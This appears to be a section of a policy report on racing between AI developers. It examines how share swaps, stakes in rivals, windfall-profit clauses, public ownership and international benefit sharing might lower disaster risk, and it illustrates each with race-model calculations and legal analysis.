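In the race model, a stake in the winner persuades a rival better than a gift to charity. A losing firm benefits from a donation only if it values the cause, while shares or a profit-sharing contract pay the firm directly. AI companies already own stakes in other AI companies, but most of these stakes are not mutual, and no owner is publicly known to have slowed down because of one.

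### What a share swap does to the race

Suppose two firms each give the other a fraction k of their shares before they race. Bova and colleagues did not model share swaps, so the result below is this report's own derivation from the payoffs in their model.

Without a swap, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity. After the swap, the winner keeps 1 − k of the prize and values it in full. The rest goes to its rival, and the winner values that part at only 1 − e. A safe win is therefore worth (1 − k) + k(1 − e), or 1 − ke. The loser values its own fraction k in full and the winner's 1 − k at 1 − e, so a safe loss is worth 1 − e + ke. The gap between winning and losing is e(1 − 2k), and dividing it by the value of winning gives the number that replaces enmity:

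new enmity = e(1 − 2k) / (1 − ke)

If the gap between winning and losing is e, donating a share t of the winnings narrows it only to e(1 − t), because winner and loser value the donation equally. If the rivals instead swap stakes of the same size, the gap closes twice as fast, because the winner gives up that share and the loser receives it.

The table uses the earlier settings (two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5) and assumes that firms value donations 80% as much as their own money (d = 0.2).

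| Fraction swapped or donated | Disaster risk, swap | Disaster risk, donation | Expected payoff, swap | Expected payoff, donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 0.10 | 19.6% | 21.2% | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0.648 | 0.622 |
| 0.40 | 6.1% | 15.4% | 0.704 | 0.651 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 13.2% | 0.750 | 0.672 |

Swapping 25% of their shares would lower the risk to 13.6%, while the firms would have to pledge about 48% of the prize to charity to get the same result. Even if they valued donated money as much as their own, donating a quarter of the prize would lower the risk only to 17.6%. The swap also costs the firms nothing on average, because the loser receives whatever the winner hands over.

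A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want to swap shares. The leader in the earlier example had a lead of 0.3, which allowed it a safety level of 0.6. If the two firms swap 23.5% of their shares, that leader can take every precaution and still win. Its payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.88, and the laggard's rises from 0.30 to 0.62. As with donations, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more would gain nothing from a swap.

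These figures assume that enmity is entirely about money. A firm may also fear its rival's victory because it distrusts the people who would control the technology, and a share of the profits doesn't reduce that distrust. If half of the enmity concerns control, swapping a quarter of the shares lowers the risk only to 18.7%, about the same as the donation. A stake therefore has little advantage over a gift when rivals mainly want power or want to keep it from each other.

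### How a stake changes the trust that firms need

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five conditions that make competing firms more likely to cooperate on safety: each firm trusts the other to be careful; both gain a lot if both are careful ("shared upside"); a careful firm loses little if its rival hurries; a firm that hurries gains little over a careful rival; and both do badly if both hurry.

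A stake mainly affects the third and fourth conditions. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, giving the loser 40 made no difference when both firms chose the same pace. When their paces differed, it helped the careful firm and hurt the hurried one. Askell and colleagues similarly write that a race is harder to solve if winning is worth much more than losing.

Their condition for cooperation also shows how much a firm would need to trust its rival. When the winner keeps everything, no amount of trust is enough. If the loser gets 40, a firm does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to be careful too. If the loser gets 45, the threshold drops to 40%. So a stake can make up for a good deal of suspicion only if it is close to an even split.

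Askell and colleagues add that trust and incentives reinforce each other, because a firm that sees its rival gaining from cooperation has more reason to expect the rival to cooperate. They also note that caution may benefit two firms overall but leave one of them worse off, in which case cooperation is more likely if the firms can redistribute the gains. Giving the lagging firm a stake in the winner is one way to do this.

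### What airline tickets show about owning both competitors

Economists have studied a related arrangement called common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies. An investor with shares in two airlines gains little when one cuts fares to take passengers from the other. If managers act in that investor's interest, the airlines should compete less hard.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested whether common ownership reduced competition on American air routes. When common ownership on a route rose, ticket prices tended to rise too. The pattern held even when they used only the ownership changes that resulted from the combination of two large asset managers, which was unlikely to have been driven by conditions on any particular route. Counting common ownership also raised measured market concentration by ten times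 the increase that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. In *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) described the work as potentially the first empirical evidence that this very common pattern of ownership reduced competition.

Other economists dispute the result. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone concluded that common ownership has no anti-competitive effect in the airline industry. They relied on placebo tests, which check whether a correlation survives when the supposed cause is removed from the data. Schmalz and Tecu defended the original finding in a reply.

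*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that airline prices rose with common ownership inside the industry but fell when the airlines' owners also held companies in other industries. Ownership by the giant fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower prices, and common ownership by other shareholders with higher ones. A plausible reason is that an investor who owns shares across the whole economy also owns the businesses that buy the tickets.

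For AI, this last finding could favor either care or speed. An investor who owns a bit of everything would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, but its other companies would profit from getting cheap and capable AI sooner. The airline studies also measure prices, which companies change often and rivals can see. None of them tests whether shared owners make companies spend more on safety or delay a product, so they offer only weak support for the idea that a stake would slow an AI race.

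### Do AI companies that own their rivals race less?

Two of Anthropic's competitors together own more than a quarter of it. Amazon held 14.6% at the November listing and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the listing price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon sells its Nova models and Google sells Gemini, which it pitches to many of the same business customers that Anthropic pitches Claude to.

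Of all the AI companies, Microsoft comes closest to the position of an investor who owns shares in two rival airlines, because it has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and Fortune (2026) reported that it committed $5 billion to Anthropic late that year. It then bought more shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

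In the race model, a one-way stake reduces the disaster risk less than a swap of stakes does. If one of two firms owned 13.4% of the other, with no stake held in return, the risk would be about 20.7% by the derivation above, compared with 22.9% without any stake. Even that reduction assumes the owner's managers value a dollar from the stake as much as any other dollar.

Google's managers have less reason to pause than the size of its Anthropic stake suggests. Executives typically hold shares in their own company, and the stake made up only about 4% of the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet was valued at about $3.49 trillion three days before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. If Alphabet's shares fell by 10% because Google had paused its best models, Anthropic's would have to rise by about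 240% to make up the loss. Google would get back 13.4 cents of every dollar of profit that moved from it to Anthropic, but this stake would return nothing from profit that moved to OpenAI.

The stakes also give their owners almost no say over Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold the same non-voting Class N stock as Anthropic's fund, and Google's contract limits it to 15% of the company. The lack of votes matters less for Google's own pace, because a stake softens a race by giving its owner something to lose, whether or not it carries votes. But Google cannot use its shares to make Anthropic more careful.

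Contracts may give the investors more influence than their shares do. Zinner reports that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first. A supplier with that power could slow Anthropic down, but it would have a commercial motive, and its own models would benefit.

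Much of the money creates the opposite incentive. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. AMD's investment depended on its chips being delivered and deployed. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the capacity. Cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through them, and these sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

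The fee resembles a profit-sharing contract, since it pays a competitor whenever Anthropic sells more. It may make Google and Amazon less afraid of losing to Anthropic, but it also gives them a reason to help Anthropic grow quickly. None of the published terms pays anyone to slow down.

### Selling shares to the whole world

Bostrom later suggested a wider use of ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which describes one or more companies building AGI under government regulation while people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates this arrangement. In a preface, he wrote that he did not have very high conviction in the model but thought it useful to work it out for comparison with others.

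In his example, any one country could own up to about 20% of a single American company. Everyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Anyone could therefore share in the profits, while influence over the company would depend partly on cooperation.

Bostrom also thinks that clearly owning shares would reassure people more than hoping for the owners' generosity. If AI made its owners unimaginably rich, even a slightly generous shareholder could provide for everyone else with a tiny fraction of the fortune. But in the years before superintelligence, people may not find this prospect realistic enough to comfort them or to stop them from taking desperate steps to increase their share.

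He expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects even if they owned a lot of American AI stock and trusted the United States to respect their property, because Washington could still refuse to export the best systems. Owning shares might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects "at the margins". He suggests that rivals might step back altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk to humanity's survival.

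The race model gives a similar result for money alone. If enmity (e) is 0.5, a laggard that owns 20% of the leader behaves as if its enmity were 0.4, so the leader can take every precaution with a lead of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The stake helps in close races, but the laggard still gains from overtaking the leader, and it has paid full price for its shares.

### Mergers and competition law

Two firms that each own half of the other are financially merged. Each gains as much if the other wins, so the risk in the bottom row of the table is zero. OpenAI had said it was open to such a merger, and in Bostrom's single-company version, the company can buy its competitors.

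If two of five firms merge, the race continues among four. In the race model, with the same settings, this lowers the disaster risk from 45.2% to 39.0%, provided the merged firm is no more capable than each of the others. Lowering the risk to 22.9% would require the five firms to become two. If two of the five swap stakes instead, both still race against the other three.

Competition law is an obstacle to the larger arrangements. In the United States, the Clayton Act bars a company from buying shares in another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, but it exempts purchases made solely for investment. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A passive stake like Google's is therefore the easiest kind to defend in court, but also the least likely to change anyone's behavior. If two leading developers swapped a quarter of their shares and agreed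 to slow down, regulators could see this as an agreement between competitors to give customers less.

Even passive stakes have drawn regulators' attention. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or manage.

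Competition law protects competition because it usually benefits customers, as a price war does. Askell and colleagues argue that safety should be treated differently, because competition that leads firms to neglect it harms the public, and the firms themselves may dislike the result. They add that firms can agree not to compete by cutting safety and still compete on research. This argument applies less clearly to a pause, because a pause limits the research itself.

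Bostrom proposes that the American government remove the legal obstacle by waiving antitrust enforcement, but customers would then lose protection and might pay more and wait longer for better products. A narrower waiver could cover only a share swap tied to a safety standard that a regulator supervises. Askell and colleagues cite the nuclear power industry's self-inspection body as a precedent for such supervision, because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. The nuclear body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which has no such agreement.

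## Can a rival trust the promise?

A rival has good reason to doubt a promise to share windfall profits, because the payment falls due when the firm that owes it is richer than any company in history. American law would probably let directors make the promise early and prevent shareholders from undoing it later, but it gives much weaker protection against a firm that sells its technology before the profits arrive. With a tax or a public stake, domestic firms would not have to trust each other, but foreign rivals would not be bound.

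### The commitment problem

Before a race is decided, a firm may gain by promising to share, since the promise can calm its rivals, please its staff and reassure governments. Once the firm has won, paying brings it little beyond a good name. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone would benefit from making a binding promise now but will want to break it later. Offers conditional on a rival's restraint are especially vulnerable, because a laggard that held back cannot recover its chance to overtake if the leader refuses to pay.

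Even a small doubt that the winner will pay can remove the incentive to be careful. In the first section's example, with a prize of 100 and 40 promised to the loser, each firm did better by being careful if its rival was careful too. That holds only if the firms think the winner is at least 94% likely to pay, because otherwise the loser expects less than the 37.5 needed to make being careful worthwhile. In the race model, a pledge that firms doubt still lowers the risk of disaster somewhat. If two firms pledge half the prize and value donations 80% as much as their own money, the risk is 13.2% when they fully trust the pledge, 20.8% when they think it has a one in four chance of being kept, and 22.9% with no pledge.

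O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might outspend its opponents in court, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggested choosing courts with a wide reach and a stable record of enforcement, and making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also own part of the firm and have access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. These terms would help against a firm that obeys courts reluctantly, but not against one that can ignore court rulings.

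### May directors sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors can promise to give away up to half of each additional dollar of profit without breaching their duties to shareholders. They relied mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

Delaware allows companies to give to charity, and under the business judgment rule its courts defer to directors' decisions. The benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, so goodwill counts. Gifts must also be reasonable, and the courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court approved it without settling the point.

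Under the 2020 schedule, a firm would exceed the 10% guide once its profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

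This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. By the earlier estimates, signing costs a firm less than $1 billion if its chance of a windfall is remote, but hundreds of billions if it has good prospects of an early one. Goodwill and easier recruitment might be worth the smaller sum to a large company, but hardly the larger one. The firms whose promises matter most to rivals therefore have the weakest legal case for making them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more room than an ordinary company because they are public benefit corporations.

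O'Keefe and colleagues discussed Chinese law only briefly and stressed that none of them was an expert in it. Under China's Company Law, companies must observe social morality and business ethics and "bear social responsibilities". Courts do not enforce this language, but it gives directors more encouragement to donate than Delaware law does. China also offers tax deductions for corporate donations, and some local governments give donors extra points towards a certificate of social responsibility. These provisions help show whether a Chinese firm may make the promise, but a rival still wouldn't know whether a Chinese court would force a leading national company to pay an international fund.

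### Could shareholders block the payment later?

Suppose a firm signs a windfall clause, earns a windfall decades later and is willing to pay, but a shareholder sues to stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that signing might have been lawful even though paying would breach the directors' duties. They thought courts should reject that argument, since companies often make reasonable contracts that turn out badly.

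Even if the shareholder won that argument, a Delaware judge would weigh the harm to innocent third parties before blocking the payment. Shareholders of the energy company El Paso asked a court to let the company seek better offers despite its merger agreement with Kinder Morgan, while holding Kinder Morgan to the deal. The judge thought the shareholders would probably prove wrongdoing but refused their request, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms. A distributor with a contract should get similar protection, provided it had no part in any wrongdoing by the directors.

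Shareholders would also have little time to sue, because Delaware courts generally allow only three years from signing for such claims. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986, and the court rejected their argument that each payment was a new wrong. A clause signed well before a windfall should therefore be safe from lawsuits by the firm's shareholders.

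The firm itself would also be bound. If the distributor takes on duties, such as publicising the firm's gifts, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even without them, American courts have traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charities. California and New York require someone to have acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that setting up a distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough.

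### Ways out of paying

A firm might be able to keep its money without defying a court if the contract leaves it a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues considered three such ways out.

The firm could avoid paying by shifting profits to an affiliate that never signed, much as multinationals have shifted profits to avoid tax. The remedy is to bind the parent company and count all of the group's profits. Accounting rules already include the earnings of majority-owned subsidiaries in the parent's income statement, and moving profits to escape the clause could count as a fraudulent transfer. This remedy is convincing for an ordinary corporate group, though the contract would also need to cover ventures in which the firm owns less than half.

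A firm could also evade a windfall clause by paying its profits to shareholders as dividends before the distributor collects. If the clause is legally binding, this would be illegal, because the clause creates a liability and a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities. A non-binding promise lacks this protection. Will Greenman, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a subtler version in which the firm buys assets from its own shareholders at inflated prices. To prevent this, the contract would have to require fair prices in such deals.

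The last way to evade the clause, selling the technology to a firm that has not signed, is the hardest to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the sale price would count as profit. In their example, the clause takes two-thirds of an AI's value, so shareholders keep one-third whether the firm holds the AI or sells it at full value. Shareholders would lose money if the firm sold it for less, and directors who agreed to such a sale would breach their duties.

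The reply assumes that the clause takes the same fraction of the sale price as of later profits. Under the 2020 schedule, it can take a much smaller fraction of the price. Suppose GWP stays at $110 trillion, and a firm's only valuable unit has a 5% chance of earning $2.2 trillion a year indefinitely and otherwise earns nothing. At a 10% annual discount rate, success would be worth $22 trillion, so a fair price today is $1.1 trillion.

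| | Firm keeps the unit | Firm sells at the fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the clause | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Expected cost of the clause | $115 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Left for shareholders | $985 billion | $1,090 billion |

Even at an honest price, selling saves the shareholders about $105 billion. They save because the schedule's rates rise with profits, and a sale replaces a small chance of an enormous profit with a smaller, certain one. This advantage disappears once the windfall is certain, so the reply works best when the firm has already succeeded.

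Greenman described a version in which shareholders also keep their claim on the windfall. A well-informed shareholder believes one unit has a 30% chance of triggering the clause soon, but few others agree. The shareholder gets the firm to exchange the unit for shares in a buyer that has not signed the clause, and the firm passes those shares to its own shareholders. They still own part of the unit through the buyer, and any payment owed is based on the low value that others put on the unit.

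### What would a court order?

A clause could forbid such sales, but the ban is only as effective as the remedy for breaking it. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, argued that English courts would often provide no adequate remedy. He considered only English law but noted that other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

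The distributor, as the other party to the contract, would be the one to sue. It could ask for damages (money to make up for its loss) or specific performance (a court order to do what the contract requires).

Damages are available by right, but a court will not compensate a lost chance that is no more than "remote speculation". If the firm broke the contract before earning a windfall, the distributor would have to show that the firm had a real prospect of profits above 1% of world output. Much of the evidence would be in the firm's own messages and technical records. Judges may find such claims easier to believe now that AI companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, but a firm's lawyers could point to losses like OpenAI's $39 billion in 2025.

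Specific performance is at the judge's discretion, and Bridge identified three obstacles to it. English courts don't grant it to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise. They may also refuse it when money would be an adequate substitute, and the clause is a promise to pay money. And they will not force a firm to break a contract with a good-faith buyer, so selling the AI to an unsuspecting company would prevent the court from ordering the firm to keep its promise. The distributor could seek an injunction before the sale, but software rights can change hands faster than anyone could get to court. English courts do disregard sham companies, so the firm could not escape its promise by selling the AI to one.

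Bridge concluded that breaking the promise would usually be cheaper than keeping it. If a firm owes $230 billion and a lawsuit costs $1 billion, refusing to pay is cheaper unless the court is more than 99.6% likely to order full payment. He acknowledged that this calculation ignores the damage to the firm's reputation, its political risk and its leaders' consciences.

His argument is strongest before the windfall. He foresaw no such problem in suing for money already owed once the firm has the profits, and the published formula makes the sum easy to calculate. The promise is weakest just before a windfall, when a race may be at its most intense and rivals most need reassurance.

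Bridge proposed several repairs and doubted most of them. Independent experts could estimate the lost chance instead of a judge, but the firm would want sceptics on the panel. The contract could state that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike this out as a penalty. He thought a promise of a unique class of shares was more likely to work, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something money cannot replace. He also raised the possibility of a trust giving the distributor part ownership of the AI, so that its claim would hold against a buyer, though he had not explored this in detail. Someone would still have to prove which system the trust covered.

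Publicity might help too, because a buyer who knew about the clause would find it harder to claim good faith. But *England & Wales & Windfalls*, from the same series, advised against loud publicity because of competition law.

American courts can enforce a charitable pledge even if the charity gave nothing in return, which removes one of Bridge's obstacles. The problem of the innocent buyer probably remains. O'Keefe and colleagues expected courts to protect the distributor from angry shareholders because it is an innocent third party, but courts would protect an innocent buyer against the distributor for the same reason.

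### Making the promise firmer

The best protection is to put something valuable beyond the firm's reach before anyone knows who will win. The table compares six ways to make a promise more binding.

| Device | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small early payments | They are evidence that the firm meant to be bound, and they get the distributor working | The firm can stop when the large payments begin |
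| Shares handed over now | The recipient already owns part of the firm and does not have to collect a debt | The firm can issue new shares or move its best assets elsewhere |
| Independent trustees | People outside the firm decide whether to press a claim | Trustees without information or money can do little |
| Veto rights | An outsider can refuse a sale of the AI or a change in the terms | The outsider must hear about it in time |
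| Several parties able to sue | One timid or captured distributor cannot let the firm off | Each still faces the limits on what courts will order |
| Escrow, in which a neutral party holds the payment until an agreed condition is met | The money is already out of the firm's hands | Profits that do not yet exist cannot be set aside |

Handing over shares makes the biggest difference because the firm must then act to get their value back, whereas a distributor with only a promise must sue to get its money. The recipient must be independent, however, and Anthropic's wholly owned fund is not. Veto rights protect against the parties to a promise agreeing among themselves to rewrite it, as happened with OpenAI's profit cap.

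O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside party to be able to sue the distributor's managers, an idea they borrowed from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. A windfall clause could similarly let signatories sue one another, so that a firm that lost the race could sue the winner for failing to pay. Losing firms would have the expertise to spot a disguised sale, but a rival might also use lawsuits to harass a firm that had kept its word.

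Escrow works better for conditional offers than for windfall clauses. A leader cannot deposit profits it has not earned, but it could deposit shares and have a neutral party release them to a laggard that kept to an agreed limit. The laggard would then not have to trust the leader to pay, though both would have to trust whoever judged whether the laggard had kept to the limit.

All of this costs more than a bare promise. A windfall clause seems cheap to sign largely because payment is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a fund holding AI companies' shares from the start would get firms used to sharing before the stakes were high, but that its immediate cost would make them less willing to agree.

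### Taxes and public stakes

Governments can require firms to share their windfall, which avoids the need for signatures. O'Keefe and colleagues thought firms might comply more fully with a tax than with their clause, because states have more power to enforce payment. They did not want the clause to replace taxation, and suggested that an independent global body could decide when a fair and broadly legitimate tax should replace the clause. But they warned that a windfall tax would be much harder to pass after the windfall, when the winning firm would have enormous resources for lobbying.

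The most ambitious American proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies that reached the threshold later would also owe it, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

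Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If the companies grew, the gains would also pay for housing, education and health care. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, seven commissioners to manage the fund and use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people".

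Unlike most pledges to share, the bill is partly meant to make restraint possible. In Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". With half the shares in every large American developer, the commission might delay all of them at once, so none would fear losing ground to another. The commission's power would depend on how the law treated special voting shares, such as those of Anthropic's founders.

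The financial effect on the race would probably be smaller. Private owners would keep half of whatever their firm won and would get only the public payment if a rival won. In the race model, if firms value the public's half only a tenth as much as their own money, the risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 21.0%. The commission could also come under pressure to favour growth, because a long pause that halved the value of the shares would cut each American's payment by about $500.

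According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, the bill has "virtually no chance" of passing Congress, and most large technology companies are likely to resist it fiercely. Critics pointed out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any public company. O'Keefe and colleagues had also warned that if the American government acquired companies' shares, the companies could sue, arguing that this was a taking of property that requires compensation.

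Milder versions have more support. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and President Trump has considered having the government buy shares in AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put any government stakes into accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. None of these proposals, as reported, would give the public half of the industry or comparable power to slow it.

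Sanders's bill would apply only to American companies. A developer in China would keep its shares and its whole prize, and the commission would have no vote in its decisions. In the race model, even when firms value the public's half of the prize 80% as much as their own money, the risk falls to 18.5% if only one of two firms has to give up half, compared with 13.2% if both do. Congress could tax a foreign company's American sales or keep it out of the American market, but it could not easily take shares in a company whose home government refused to cooperate. A later Congress could also repeal the law, so foreign governments could not count on American restraint to last.

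## Could a leading country buy restraint by sharing AI's benefits?

A leading country could probably win cooperation from countries that have no frontier AI programme, because steady access to advanced AI may be worth more to them than a small chance of building it. A close competitor would be much harder to persuade. It would want a large share of the benefits and probably some control over the technology, and it would have to trust a country that might soon be powerful enough to ignore its promises.

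*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines international benefit sharing as efforts to give other countries faster and wider access to AI's economic and social benefits. Some supporters hope to help poorer countries grow, or to let them develop and regulate AI on their own terms. Others want to win allies or to persuade governments to accept safety rules, and this last aim is the one relevant to an AI race. A promise between countries can also cover foreign developers, unlike a national tax or public stake.

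### What a country can share

Dennis and colleagues identify three things a country can share. The table compares them for a leading country that wants to reward restraint without creating a stronger rival.

| What the leader shares | What it is worth to a laggard | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help the laggard build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources (chips, cloud computing, data, training, know-how) | A lot if the country already has engineers and infrastructure, otherwise little | Cloud computing, yes; skills and know-how, no | Yes, directly |
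| Access to AI systems | A lot if the country has nothing comparable | Online services, yes; downloaded models, no | A little through a monitored service, more through a downloaded model |
| Money | Useful to any country, for any purpose | Future payments, yes; money already paid, no | Only if the country can buy chips and hire researchers |

Development resources are the riskiest to share. A group of countries could pool computing power, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or a leader could pay for foreign developers' cloud computing. The leader can switch off cloud computing at any time but cannot recall chips it has shipped, although these soon become outdated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that companies must keep buying new generations of chips to compete at the frontier, so a leader could punish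 a broken agreement by stopping deliveries.

Chips alone do little for a country that lacks the people to use them. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India had stayed there. If the recipient does have the people, the leading country could limit what the chips can do. Belfield describes chips with restricted connections to one another, so that users could run existing models on them but could not join them into the large clusters that frontier training needs.

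Access to finished systems is easier to control. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use benefit sharing in negotiations, Justen (2024) suggests offering models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as healthcare, or a monitored service that runs slowly and refuses dangerous requests. Even ordinary access would be valuable in poor countries. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, more than a fifth of average annual income in a typical low-income country. But a subscription would be useless to the third or so of the world's people who had no reliable internet connection.

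Access can also help a country build its own models. Developers increasingly train AI on text written by other AI systems, and Dennis and colleagues note that producing good text of this kind requires a powerful system. A leader that sells unlimited access may therefore also be supplying training material.

Money is the most flexible benefit, so recipients may prefer it to goods of equal value. A government could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or several governments could set up a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends abroad. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that.

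A leader that can withdraw benefits can punish cheating, but the recipient risks losing something it depends on. A country that has planned its public services around a foreign AI system could be worse off after losing access than if it had never accepted it. Justen concludes that revocable benefits, such as access to a model, need more credible promises behind them than cash does.

### Sharing as a bargaining tool

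In his essay, Justen asks what the United States could get in return for sharing AI's benefits. He cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. After the Second World War, the United States sent money and modern technology to Western Europe and gained stronger alliances and new markets for its goods.

Sharing AI's benefits could first help build a coalition for safe AI. Under O'Keefe's later proposal, "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate AI for safety at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. The shared benefits would "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation."

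Justen's other use is closer to buying restraint. If the United States had a secure lead, it could slow down to make time for safety research, testing and difficult decisions. To get that lead, it might give competitors AI systems that are useful mainly for defence, in return for credible promises to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American models. It might also offer protection and money to allies such as Taiwan that make essential equipment, in return for stricter export controls.

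The deal requires restraint from the laggard in the hope that the United States will spend its lead on safety, but nothing obliges the United States to do so. Justen acknowledges that an American project might instead build new models faster than its safety work could keep up. A laggard that feared a resulting disaster would have reason to ask for limits on the leader too.

Justen distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power between the two countries roughly as it was, from sharing power, which changes it. The leader shares benefits when it sends aid or grants monitored access to a model. Justen's examples of sharing power are handing over the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make it work), supplying offensive military technology, and giving another country a veto over how the leader develops or uses its most advanced AI. The two categories overlap, since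 a large enough payment that the leader cannot take back also gives the recipient power.

Justen doubts that the United States could persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI by sharing benefits alone. China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping. A veto or a copy of the model would be harder to take away than a subscription, so he thinks power sharing should be an option in such negotiations.

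Any such deal requires the other country to believe that the benefits will arrive. Justen suggests that the United States start by making and keeping small promises about AI, to build a good record before more is at stake. International inspectors could check compliance, each side could take small steps that it can reverse, and formal treaties could set penalties in advance. He also floats having both countries deposit assets in escrow, with whichever breaks the deal forfeiting its deposit.

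He accepts that these methods may stop working if one country nears an overwhelming military and economic advantage. That country could then break almost any promise with few consequences, and others might refuse a deal simply because they expected it to do so.

Another problem is that the American government can promise only what it controls, and most of the benefits may go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Unless the government worked closely with these companies, it might have little to offer beyond its extra tax revenue.

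### How large would the offer have to be?

The first section's example of a leader and a laggard competing for a prize of 100 also applies to countries. The careful leader wins unless the laggard hurries and overtakes it, in which case the laggard's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

Let p be the laggard's chance of winning if it races, r the chance that its system then causes a disaster, q the probability it assigns to the leader keeping its word, and s the promised share of the prize. The laggard does better by accepting when

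q × s > p × (1 − r)

There is also a limit to how much the leader would offer. Without a deal, it still wins with probability 1 − p, so it gains nothing by giving away more than a fraction p of the prize. The table applies both conditions to three made-up laggards.

| Laggard | Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share, full trust | Smallest acceptable share, 90% trust | Smallest acceptable share, 50% trust | Most the leader would pay |
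|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier programme | 1% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Distant follower | 10% | 8 | 8.9 | 16 | 10 |
| Close competitor | 40% | 32 | 35.6 | 64 | 40 |

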